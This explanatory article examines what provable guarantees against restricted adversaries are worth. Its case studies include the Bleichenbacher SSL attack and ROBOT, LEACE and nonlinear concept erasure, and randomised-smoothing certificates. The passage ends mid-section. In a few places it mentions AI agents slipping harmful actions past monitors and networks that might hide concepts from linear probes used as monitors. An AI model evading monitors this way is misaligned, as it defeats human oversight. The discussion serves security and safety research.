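# What safety guarantees against a restricted class of adversaries are worth

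## What a guarantee against a restricted adversary says

In computer security and parts of machine learning, a *guarantee* is a proved statement that a system keeps some property no matter what an adversary does within stated limits. The adversary may be a person attacking the system, a program, or an AI system trying to get around the people who oversee it. The limits on what an adversary may see, change, compute and seek define the *adversary class*, which is the set of attackers the guarantee covers.

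Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind about several properties of AI systems. Some show that no simple classifier can detect a concept such as gender in a model's internal representations. Others show that changes to an input below a certain size can't alter the model's answer. Still others limit how much anyone can learn about a person from a system trained on that person's data, or how often an AI agent can get a harmful action past a monitor. All of these guarantees exclude some attackers, and their practical worth depends a good deal on who those attackers are and whether the system is likely to face them.

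### The general form

Most such guarantees have the same form: if the system meets certain conditions, then for every adversary in class A, with confidence at least 1 − b, property P holds up to a stated parameter.

A four-digit combination lock illustrates every part of such a guarantee. Suppose the owner picks the code at random from the 10,000 possibilities, and a thief needs five seconds to try one. In ten minutes she can try 120 codes, so her chance of finding the right one is 120 in 10,000, or 1.2 per cent, whatever order she tries them in. The lock therefore stays shut (property P) for ten minutes (the parameter) against any thief who only turns the dials (class A), with 98.8 per cent confidence (b is 0.012). The conditions are that the owner chose the code at random, the thief has not seen it, and the dials give no hint when a digit is right.

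The argument covers strategies that no thief has thought of yet, which no amount of testing could do, but it does not cover bolt cutters. The parameter trades off against the confidence, so if the thief has an hour, b rises to 7.2 per cent. Here b comes from the random choice of code. In other guarantees it comes from sampling error, because a quantity was estimated from a limited number of trials, and some guarantees have no b.

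The conditions concern the system and its owner, so they are easy to overlook when attention is on the thief. If the owner sets the code to her birthday, the theorem no longer applies, even though the lock is unchanged. Katz and Lindell hold as a principle in their cryptography textbook that a security proof should start from an exact definition, and that any unproven assumption it needs should be stated precisely and kept as small as possible. If the conditions are strong enough, the class can even include every adversary. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, prove that agreed constraints hold for every AI agent, including malicious ones, given listed assumptions about the system around the agent.

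### Ways of restricting an adversary

One way to restrict an adversary is to limit the functions it may compute. A language model turns each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the input internally. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a property off an embedding. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A guarantee can cover linear probes with any choice of weights and still not cover a probe that multiplies two of the numbers together. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

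Guarantees against attacks on a classifier's input usually assume a limit on the size of the change. A *norm* measures that size. It is a rule that gives the length of a list of numbers, and hence the distance between two lists. An image is a list of pixel values, so one norm gives the straight-line distance between two images and another gives the largest change to any single pixel. The guarantee specifies a radius in the chosen norm and covers every change within it, however the attacker chose that change.

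Security proofs in cryptography mostly assume that the attacker has limited computing power. Anyone with unlimited time can recover the private key of RSA, a widely used encryption system, by factoring a number in the public key. Proofs about RSA therefore cover only attackers with limited computing time, and they rest on the unproved assumption that no fast attack exists.

A guarantee may also cover only adversaries with limited information, such as those that can see a system's answers but not its code. Or it may assume that the adversary has a particular goal. A bound on evading a monitor might cover an agent that wants to carry out one particular harmful action, but not one that only wants to overwhelm the monitor with false alarms.

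Differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics or models that draw on personal data, looks at first like a guarantee with no restrictions. It holds against an adversary with unlimited computing power and any amount of side knowledge, as Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, explain. The definition compares what a randomised algorithm M puts out on two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. For every set O of possible outputs,

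Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O].

With ε at 0.1, adding Alice's record makes any given output at most about 1.1 times as likely. The guarantee is restricted partly by what it counts as a breach. If the published figures show that most people in Alice's district belong to one racial group, a reader can guess with some confidence that Alice does too. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the figures would have looked much the same without her. Nanayakkara and Hullman note that a ban on all such inferences would rule out most science. The guarantee also covers only the algorithm's output, so it does not protect against somebody who gets hold of the raw records, however little computing power they have.

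### Larger classes cover smaller ones

A proof about every thief who makes up to 720 tries also applies to every thief who makes up to 120, because the first group includes the second. A guarantee that covers only the smaller group leaves open what the remaining thieves can do.

In cryptography, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, treat each definition of security as a goal paired with an attack. In a *chosen-plaintext attack*, the adversary can have messages of her choice encrypted. Public-key encryption always allows this, since the encrypting key is public. In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, she can also submit ciphertexts (encrypted messages) and see what they decrypt to. In the adaptive version, she can continue after receiving the ciphertext she wants to break, as long as she does not submit that one.

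Security against the stronger attack implies security against the weaker, but Bellare and colleagues proved that if any scheme meets the weaker definition, then some scheme meets it and fails the stronger one. For example, a good scheme's decryption program could be altered to print the private key when given one special ciphertext. This change doesn't help an attacker who can only encrypt, but one who can submit ciphertexts for decryption can get the key with a single query.

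Security against a larger class of adversaries can also guarantee a further property. An encryption scheme that hides messages under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack also prevents tampering, meaning that nobody can turn one ciphertext into another whose message is meaningfully related to the original. This does not follow if the scheme is only known to hide messages under the weaker attacks.

### Floors, ceilings and kinds of failure

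A proof gives a lower bound on a system's safety against the stated class of adversaries under the stated conditions, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. For example, if some way of turning a lock's dials reliably opens it in four minutes, a guarantee that the lock will hold for ten minutes must be false for any class of adversaries that includes this attack.

A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with one method and one budget, did not get in. Similarly, an AUROC of 0.5 shows only that one particular probe did no better than chance. Many failures by able people do count as evidence, and they are the main reason for believing that factoring is hard. But they don't prove that the next attacker will fail, especially if that attacker uses an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

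A *vacuous guarantee* is a true bound so weak that it excludes nothing of practical concern. A guarantee for the lock against a thief with fourteen hours would be vacuous. She could try all 10,000 codes in that time, so the bound on her chance of success would be 100 per cent.

When somebody breaks a guaranteed system, the remedy depends on whether the guarantee covered that person. An *in-class failure* is a break by an adversary whom the guarantee was meant to cover, through an error in the proof, the code or the assumptions about the system. For example, if a thief opens the lock by feeling the dials click, the maker has a fault to correct. An *out-of-class failure* is a break by an adversary whom the guarantee never covered, such as a thief with bolt cutters. The theorem is still true, but the owner needs protection against a different class of thief.

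### The million-message attack on SSL

SSL, the forerunner of today's TLS, encrypted web traffic in the 1990s. To start a session, the visitor's browser chose a secret, encrypted it with the web server's RSA public key and sent it to the server. An RSA public key consists of a large number n and an exponent e. The sender turns a message m into the ciphertext c = m^e mod n, the remainder when m^e is divided by n, and the server uses its private exponent d to recover m as c^d mod n. Before encrypting, the browser padded the secret to fit the format in the PKCS #1 standard: a byte 00, a byte 02, at least eight random nonzero bytes, another 00, and then the secret itself. Under SSL version 3.0, a server that decrypted a message continued the session if the format was right, and otherwise sent an alert and closed the connection.

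Cryptographers believed this format was secure against chosen-plaintext attack. They also knew that RSA without padding can be broken by anyone who can get ciphertexts decrypted, but they often regarded this as a theoretical weakness because attackers seldom have access to a machine that returns decryptions. Bleichenbacher's 1998 paper *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an attacker needs only one bit of information per ciphertext, which the server's alert supplied.

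The attacker starts with a recorded ciphertext c and wants m. She picks a number s and sends the server c × s^e mod n. Because of the way powers multiply, this decrypts to m × s mod n, which is usually nonsense, and the server rejects it. Once in a few hundred thousand tries the result happens to have the right format. The server carries on, and she learns that m × s mod n begins with the bytes 00 02. If k is the length of n in bytes and B stands for 2^(8(k−2)), this means

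2B ≤ m × s mod n < 3B.

So m must lie in one of a limited set of intervals. Another accepted value of s gives another set, and m must lie where the two overlap. Soon only one interval remains, and from then on she can choose s so that each acceptance cuts it roughly in half, until a single number is left. By Bleichenbacher's formula, the first few acceptances for a 1,024-bit key take about 1.1 million ciphertexts, and all the later halving takes about 11,000.

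The formula rests on heuristic assumptions, and Bleichenbacher gave no rigorous proof of it, but an attack does not need one. In tests against a simulated server with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, the method found the message after 300,000 to 2 million ciphertexts. A colleague, Hal Finney, checked three SSL servers and found that two of them revealed the bit the attack needs.

The damage was limited. CERT/CC (1998), a centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, advised that an intruder could recover one recorded session per attack and that the server's private key was not at risk. Bleichenbacher, Kaliski and Staddon (1998) wrote in *Recent Results on PKCS #1* that e-mail was hardly exposed, because no recipient would process a million messages and report on each. They concluded that the attack broke certain protocols built on RSA and the encoding, but not RSA or the encoding itself.

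This was an out-of-class failure for chosen-plaintext security, because the attacker submitted ciphertexts and the guarantee does not cover attackers who can do that. Bellare and colleagues took the result as a warning not to assume any property stronger than chosen-plaintext security unless someone has demonstrated it.

In 1998, though, even the weaker property was believed but not proved. Lewko, O'Neill and Smith (2013) gave the first proof in *Regularity of Lossy RSA on Subdomains and Its Applications*. It assumes that nobody who knows only the product of two secret primes p and q can efficiently tell which primes divide (p − 1)(q − 1). It also needs long random padding, and Lewko and colleagues note that chosen-plaintext attacks succeed when the padding is short. They called the key settings impractical because an 8,192-bit key was needed to cover messages of about 128 bits. Smith and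 Zhang (2015) then showed, in *On the Regularity of Lossy RSA*, that a key lemma in the proof was false. They repaired most of the results and raised the message length covered from less than a thirty-second of the key's length to about a quarter. The secret in an SSL handshake takes up 48 bytes, which is three eighths of the length of a 1,024-bit key, so neither theorem applies to a handshake with such a key.

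One remedy was a new encoding, OAEP, with a security proof that does cover chosen-ciphertext attackers. A proof that covers the right class of attackers can still guarantee little, and this one is loose. Boldyreva (2009), in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP*, observes that the level of security it guarantees at practical key sizes is "not very high".

The designers of TLS kept the old format and tried to stop the server from revealing whether the padding was valid. A server that finds bad padding must substitute a random secret and continue, so that every forged attempt fails later and in the same way. Jonsson and Kaliski, in *On the Security of RSA Encryption in TLS*, tied the security of the RSA handshake to a stated assumption about the difficulty of inverting RSA. The guarantee now covered attackers who submit ciphertexts, but implementers still had to write the code correctly.

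That proved hard. Earlier evaluations had found most open-source TLS programs secure, but Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, scanned live servers and found almost a third of the 100 most popular domains vulnerable, including Facebook and PayPal. Some servers leaked the bit through a dropped connection, a timeout or a duplicate alert. Böck and colleagues used the leak to sign a message with the private key behind Facebook's web certificate. The attack used the same mathematics as in 1998, but these were in-class failures caused by the code. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026), an internet standard of July 2026, forbids RSA key exchange in TLS 1.2. Aviram writes that variants of the attack "arise every few years" because the countermeasure is so difficult to implement.

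## Removing a concept from the reach of linear probes

The SSL attack depended on what the attacker could see, whereas guarantees about concept erasure assume she can compute only certain functions. *Concept erasure* changes a model's embeddings to prevent readers from recovering a chosen property, such as a person's gender, while keeping the embeddings useful for other purposes. A company might want software that sorts biographies by profession without relying on gender. A hospital might want to share embeddings of its X-rays without revealing how it treated the patients.

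*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact condition for putting a concept out of the reach of linear probes, and a formula for the smallest change that meets it.

### Linear guardedness and equal means

A linear predictor is a linear probe without the threshold. It gives an embedding X the score b + w·X, with weights w and a constant b. A loss function penalises scores that fit the true label badly. An embedding has *linear guardedness* for a concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which ignores the embedding. If 46 per cent of a set of biographies describe women, for example, a constant predictor might give every biography a 46 per cent chance of describing a woman. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two scores is never more than the average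 of their penalties, as with squared error and the log loss of logistic regression.

Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean embedding.

Suppose first that the class means are all equal to m, and take any linear predictor. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. So within each class, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. Because the score is linear, the average score in a class is b + w·m, which is the same for every class. Writing L for the loss and Z for the label,

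E[L(b + w·X, Z)] ≥ Σ_z Pr(Z = z) × L(b + w·m, z).

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor that gives every input the score b + w·m. No linear predictor can therefore beat the best constant one.

For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant one. It is enough to look at the log loss. With two classes, let Z be 1 or 0 and let p be the share of cases with Z = 1. The predictor turns its score into a probability q, and the derivative of the log loss with respect to the score is q − Z. The best constant predictor has w = 0. If no small change to b or w improves on it, then

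E[q − Z] = 0 and E[(q − Z)X] = 0.

With w = 0, q is constant, so the first equation gives q = p. The second then gives p × E[X] = E[ZX] = p × E[X | Z = 1]. The mean embedding of class 1 therefore equals the overall mean, and so does the mean of class 0. The proof in *LEACE* extends this to any number of classes.

Equal means are also equivalent to zero covariance between the label and every number in the embedding, so one can check a statement about all possible linear predictors by calculating these covariances.

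### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Let u be the vector of covariances between each coordinate of the embedding and the label. For a concept with two classes, u points along the difference between the class means. If an eraser multiplies each embedding by a matrix P and adds a constant, the covariances become Pu. The eraser therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pu = 0.

Many matrices meet this condition, including one that sends every embedding to the same point and destroys all the information. LEACE is the eraser that changes the embeddings least, measured by mean squared distance. It has three steps:

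1. Whiten: subtract the mean and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Every direction now has variance 1, and different directions are uncorrelated.
2. Project: delete the component that lies along Wu.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by the inverse of W and add the mean back.

Whitening matters because the numbers in an embedding usually correlate with one another. Part of what an eraser deletes from one number may be predictable from the others, and the eraser can put that part back if it carries no linear trace of the concept. In whitened coordinates nothing that remains is correlated with the deleted component, so deleting it removes only what the condition requires. For embeddings with mean zero and a two-class concept, the three steps amount to

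r(x) = x − u × (uᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

Take embeddings of two numbers with Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and suppose that only the first number covaries with the concept, so that u points along (1, 0). Then uᵀΣ⁻¹ is (2/3, −1/3) and uᵀΣ⁻¹u is 2/3. The formula subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first number and leaves the second alone:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂).

For the point (3, 2), whitening gives about (1.94, 0.94), the projection gives (0.37, 1.37), and unwhitening gives (1, 2). LEACE has replaced the first number with the best linear estimate of it from the second. Setting the first number to zero would also have guarded the concept, but the mean squared change would have been 2 instead of 1.5.

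Belrose and colleagues tried the method on embeddings of short biographies from BERT, an early language model. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. A classifier of professions lost little accuracy, falling from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The gap between genders in how often it identified a profession correctly also shrank, from a root mean square of 0.198 across professions to 0.084.

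But refitting the profession classifier to the erased embeddings raised the gap again, to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the averages for all women and all men. The gap compares women and men in the same profession, and their averages can differ even when the overall averages are equal.

### What equal means leave behind

Suppose four embeddings, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are equally common, and each is labeled by the sign of x₁ × x₂. The embeddings with each label average to (0, 0), so the covariance between the embeddings and the label is zero. LEACE therefore changes nothing, even though multiplying the two coordinates recovers every label.

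The example also shows that the protection is incomplete even against linear probes. A probe that predicts "positive" when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 gets three of the four labels right, while a constant guess gets two. The theorem allows this because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss.

AUROC is not a convex loss, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equal group means do not make every linear score uninformative as measured by AUROC. Suppose every member of one group scores 0, while nine tenths of the other group score 1 and the rest score −9. Both groups average 0, but the score ranks a random member of the second group above a random member of the first 90 per cent of the time. Logistic regression would find nothing, since its best fit is a constant, but an attacker who looked at a histogram of the scores would see the difference. So the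 adversary class consists of linear predictors judged by a convex loss, which is narrower than the phrase "all linear classifiers" in the abstract of *LEACE* suggests.

A second classifier can also recover a concept from the output of a linear one. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2023) studied this in *Log-linear Guardedness and Its Implications*. Many classifiers compute one linear score per class and convert the scores into probabilities with softmax, a nonlinear function that raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

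A classifier that tells the four embeddings above apart can give the four classes the scores x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. For the embedding (1, 1), these scores are 2, −2, 0 and 0, and the first two classes have a combined probability of 0.79. That probability is also 0.79 for (−1, −1), but 0.21 for the other two embeddings. A linear probe that adds two of the published probabilities can therefore recover a label that no linear predictor trained with a convex loss could find in the embedding. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge this leak and note that the two classifiers combined are no longer linear. Someone who publishes all the class probabilities may unintentionally supply the nonlinear step.

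### Face photographs and chest radiographs

How much of a concept survives in practice depends on where real models store it. He and colleagues tested this first on CelebA, a public set of 202,599 face photographs labelled for 40 attributes. They chose 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and treated one in each pair as the permitted task and the other as the secret. They took the embeddings from four vision models. They fitted LEACE, trained the attackers and tested them on photographs of three separate groups of people.

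On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe for the secret had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair and every model. This was guaranteed, because a linear probe that minimises log loss on data with equal class means gives everybody the same score. The result is a check on the code and isn't evidence about new photographs.

On new people, a linear attacker averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. The eraser had equalised the means in one sample, but the means for other people differed slightly. If the data holder had promised protection for new people, this would be a small failure within the restricted class of adversaries, since the attacker was linear and only the assumption about the data was wrong.

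A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903, a large failure outside the class of linear probes that LEACE protects against. The embeddings stored most of these attributes in ways that a modest nonlinear model could use, so LEACE did little against this adversary.

The medical test was closer to a real release. CANDID-PTX contains 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. In the scenario, a hospital shares embeddings so that others can train software to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It wants to hide which patients had a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. The attacker might be a participating hospital that knows the tube status of its own patients and uses it to train a classifier that predicts the status of other patients.

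About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, against 11 per cent of those without a tube. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone would therefore give an AUROC of 0.886. The hospital cannot prevent this if it wants the diagnosis to be detectable from the embedding, but it can hope to prevent anyone from learning more about the tube from the embedding than they could from the diagnosis.

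He and colleagues applied two common audits to the erased embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. The first fits a linear probe for the tube and checks that it does no better than chance. The probe scored 0.5 on the fitting data, as the erasure guarantees. The second checks that the best attack does no better than predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone. The attack scored 0.804 and the diagnosis alone 0.886, so the embeddings passed this audit too.

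They then gave the attacker the diagnosis and measured how well she could rank patients who shared it. Her AUROC was 0.771 (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797), so the embeddings still leaked treatment history beyond what the diagnosis reveals. Without erasure, her AUROC was 0.870, which means LEACE had removed some of the leak.

The second audit missed this leak because it used AUROC over all pairs of one patient with a tube and one without. In at least 77 per cent of those pairs, the two patients have different diagnoses. LEACE disturbs the ranking of these pairs, which lowers the attacker's overall score. The leak appears in the remaining pairs, where both patients have the same diagnosis.

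The erasure also damaged the permitted task, detecting pneumothorax. A linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Linear models were therefore harmed most on this task, and they were also the only models the erasure protected against. An honest hospital using a simple model lost much more than an attacker using a neural network.

The chest radiograph evidence comes from one pair of attributes at one hospital, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. But two other models showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.671 and 0.648 within diagnosis groups.

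### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

He and colleagues prove that a better linear eraser could not have avoided this. Global guardedness means that patients with and without a tube have the same mean embedding overall, and within-task guardedness means that this also holds among patients who share a diagnosis. If the tube and the diagnosis are associated, no embedding that meets both conditions lets a linear score separate the diagnoses on average.

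To see why, take any linear score and suppose that within-task guardedness holds. The mean score is then g₁ for patients with a pneumothorax and g₀ for patients without one, whether or not they have a tube. Of the patients with a tube, 88 per cent have a pneumothorax, so their mean score is g₀ + 0.88(g₁ − g₀). For patients without a tube it is g₀ + 0.11(g₁ − g₀). Global guardedness requires the difference between these two means, 0.77(g₁ − g₀), to be zero, so g₁ = g₀ and the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average.

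The same argument holds for any nonzero association, with 0.77 replaced by the difference between the two percentages. A globally guarded embedding that remains useful to linear readers must therefore have a gap between patients with and without a tube in at least one diagnosis group.

The experimental results were consistent with this. The linear probe ranked a patient with a pneumothorax and a tube above a patient with neither about 95 per cent of the time before erasure and about 61 per cent after LEACE. For patients with an untreated pneumothorax, the figure fell only from 89 to 81 per cent. LEACE had equalised the group means by lowering the scores of treated patients.

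To rule out sampling error as the explanation, He and colleagues also fitted LEACE to the same embeddings they released. A logistic regression given the diagnosis still reached AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 in the two groups.

They propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the means within each diagnosis group rather than overall. On the chest radiographs, it brought the linear probe for pneumothorax back up to 0.865 and leaked about as much within groups as LEACE (0.767 against 0.771). On CelebA, where most pairs of attributes are only weakly associated, the improvement on the permitted task did not pass the statistical test they had fixed in advance. Like LEACE, TC-LEACE did not stop neural networks from recovering the concept.

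The conflict remains even if the eraser is nonlinear. Suppose an embedding is statistically independent of the tube, so that no reader can learn about the tube from the embedding alone. If the embedding still carries information about the diagnosis, and the diagnosis is associated with the tube, someone who knows the diagnosis can learn more about the tube from the embedding.

Even without an association, independence is not enough. He and colleagues give the example of two independent coin flips and an embedding that records only whether they match. The embedding alone reveals nothing about either coin, but anyone who knows one result can work out the other. So with a perfect nonlinear eraser, the guarantee would hold whatever the adversary could compute, but it would still depend on her not knowing the diagnosis.

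### Attempts to block nonlinear readers

Linear erasure can be extended by enlarging the embedding first. With the four embeddings (±1, ±1), one could add the product x₁ × x₂ as a third number and run a linear eraser on all three, which would delete the product. Kernel methods do this with many features at once. A *kernel* is a formula that compares two inputs as if one had computed all of these features, without listing them.

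In experiments that Belrose and colleagues cite, an eraser fitted with one kernel protected poorly against readers that used another. This can happen even with three numbers, each 1 or −1 at random, when the label is the sign of their product. Both classes have the same mean for each number and for every product of two numbers, so an eraser that uses only the numbers and their pairwise products has nothing to remove. A reader that multiplies all three numbers still recovers every label.

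*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) adds that such erasers guard only against linear readers of the enlarged features, not against readers that combine those features nonlinearly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption to find it.

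Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, aims to make embeddings statistically independent of the concept. It trains a neural network to transform the embeddings so as to minimize a measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the embedding and functions of the concept. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only if the two are independent. Other terms in the objective reward keeping information about the original embedding and, where labels exist, about the permitted task. The method repeats this training in many small steps, with a recalculation between steps that makes the useful information easier to preserve.

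Training reduces an estimate of HSIC from a finite sample, which doesn't prove that the true value is zero, so the evidence that the concept is gone comes from attacks. Akbari and colleagues ran ten attackers against each result and reported the accuracy of the strongest. Three were neural networks with different random starting points. The other seven were support vector machines with different settings, which classify an embedding by its similarity to known examples. On fine-tuned BERT embeddings, the best earlier method left the strongest attacker 12 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset. Obliviator brought the attackers close to chance.

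One of their preliminary tests shows that a narrower set of attackers could easily have misled them. They erased gender with a single neural network, without the repeated steps. Their neural attackers did no better than chance, but one support vector machine still predicted gender with about 80 per cent accuracy. The neural attackers did about as well as the support vector machine when they were retrained on a version of the erased embeddings compressed into fewer numbers. The erased embeddings had still contained the information, but in a form that made the neural networks hard to train.

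Nonlinear erasure reduces accuracy on a task more when the concept and the task are closely associated, because the eraser cannot hide the concept without also removing information the task needs. Akbari and colleagues erased race, as inferred from dialect in the dataset, from embeddings of tweets, and then predicted whether each tweet was happy or sad. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, reducing the attackers' accuracy on race to 55 per cent lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4 to 74.5 per cent. When one dialect made up 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones, the same reduction lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent.

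Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) add a theorem in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. Their method trains an encoder, which turns an embedding X into an erased version, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild X from the erased version and the concept label. The training objective penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding and dependence between the erased version and the concept, which they also measure by HSIC. Since the decoder is given the concept label, the encoder doesn't need to store the concept in the erased version.

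The theorem assumes that X is a one-to-one function of the concept C and some other content U, and that U is independent of C. It also assumes that training has succeeded completely, so that the erased version is independent of C and the decoder rebuilds X without error. Call the erased version V. Because V is a function of X and independent of C, the information it holds about X is

I(X; V) = H(X | C) − H(X | V, C),

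where H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. Perfect rebuilding makes the last term zero. V then holds as much information about X as any version independent of C could, and that amount equals all the information in U.

This shows that nothing useful has to be lost under ideal conditions. It does not show that the concept has been removed, because one of the premises is that V and C are independent. Simai and colleagues say that their guarantees describe embeddings that meet the conditions and do not show that training produces such embeddings. The assumption that U is independent of C will also often be false. In biographies, for example, profession is part of the content one wants to keep, and it is associated with gender.

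They tested that assumption on artificial data by tying the concept more and more closely to one of three hidden numbers. A neural network still predicted the concept at only about the chance rate after erasure, but the erased data gradually lost the hidden number tied to the concept.

The new method gives better practical results than Obliviator. On BERT embeddings of biographies, both methods reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56 per cent, where always guessing "male" would give 54 per cent. At that level of gender accuracy, a classifier still identified the right profession 74 per cent of the time with the new method, against 61 per cent for Obliviator with profession labels and 56 per cent without them. The attackers in these comparisons were neural networks with five hidden layers. Because the support vector machine predicted gender where neural networks failed, the gender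 figures are best taken as lower bounds on the leak, although Simai and colleagues report further probes and a test of independence in an appendix.

### Readers that the linear guarantee fits

The linear guarantee fits exactly when the model that reads the embedding is known to be linear and does not adapt. An example is a hospital that computes its embeddings, erases a property from them and scores them inside its own system, using a logistic regression it trained itself, and shows outsiders only the final score. By the theorem, the average score is then the same for patients with and without the erased property. For new patients this is only approximately true, and the approximation improves with the size of the sample used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues estimate that the remaining squared difference between the group means is proportional to the number of dimensions in the embedding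 divided by the number of patients in that sample.

Sharing the embeddings themselves is different, because each recipient chooses how to read them. She can easily train a neural network, and she may already know the diagnosis. He and colleagues advise data holders who worry about such recipients to rely on access restrictions and data use agreements, or to use a nonlinear eraser that works within task groups, though they do not supply such an eraser.

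An adaptive attacker may also use the eraser's formula. Simai and colleagues tested this on methods that shift a language model's internal states towards non-toxic text. One of them, MiMiC, matches the mean and covariance of one group of states to those of another. New probes could tell which states had originally been toxic with 71.3 per cent accuracy. When the attacker first reversed the published formula, accuracy rose to 84.9 per cent, close to the 86.8 per cent for untouched states. An attacker cannot reverse LEACE this way, because it deletes a direction, but can still use any information about the concept that LEACE leaves in nonlinear form.

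The layers of a neural network are also nonlinear, so the theorem does not cover a model that keeps processing its own embeddings after erasure. Linear erasure can still have a large effect on such a model. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, this raised the error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model had evidently been using linearly encoded information about parts of speech.

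That model had finished training before the erasure. Belrose and colleagues left open whether a network trained under such erasure would learn to store the concept nonlinearly, which would also hide it from a linear probe used as a monitor.

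## How certified robustness radii are computed

A certified radius holds against attackers who know everything about a model and have unlimited computing power, as long as they change its input by no more than a stated distance. Researchers developed such guarantees in response to *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a different answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known example in which a neural network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint for people to notice.

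The usual defence is to train the model on adversarial examples. This often helps, but stronger attacks have broken many defences that came without a proof. A certificate proves *local robustness*. For a classifier f, an input x and a radius r, this means that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The double bars stand for a norm. Most published results use the ℓ2 norm, which is straight-line distance, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that an ℓ2 distance of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

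### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, where g(x) is the class that f most often returns for x plus Gaussian noise. The certificate applies to g, so anyone who wants the protection has to use g in place of f.

To certify one image, the procedure of Cohen and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value.
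2. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate, A.
3. Run f on a much larger fresh set of noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for A.
4. From the count, calculate a lower bound on pA, the probability that f answers A on a noisy copy. The bound usually has 99.9 per cent confidence.
5. If the bound is one half or less, abstain. Otherwise return A and a radius.

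The radius comes from a theorem. If pB is the probability of the runner-up class, g gives the same answer everywhere within

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. In practice the procedure assumes the worst about the runner-up and sets pB to 1 − pA, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

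The proof needs no assumption about f. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker moves the image by δ, which moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. We know only that f answers A on 99 per cent of the old cloud, so we need to find the fewest votes A could get on the new one. The worst f for the defender puts its 1 per cent of other answers where new copies most outnumber old ones, which is far out in the direction of δ. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistical testing shows that this f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

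In the example, that boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by 1, A still gets 63 per cent of the votes. In general A gets at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of them, which is more than half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

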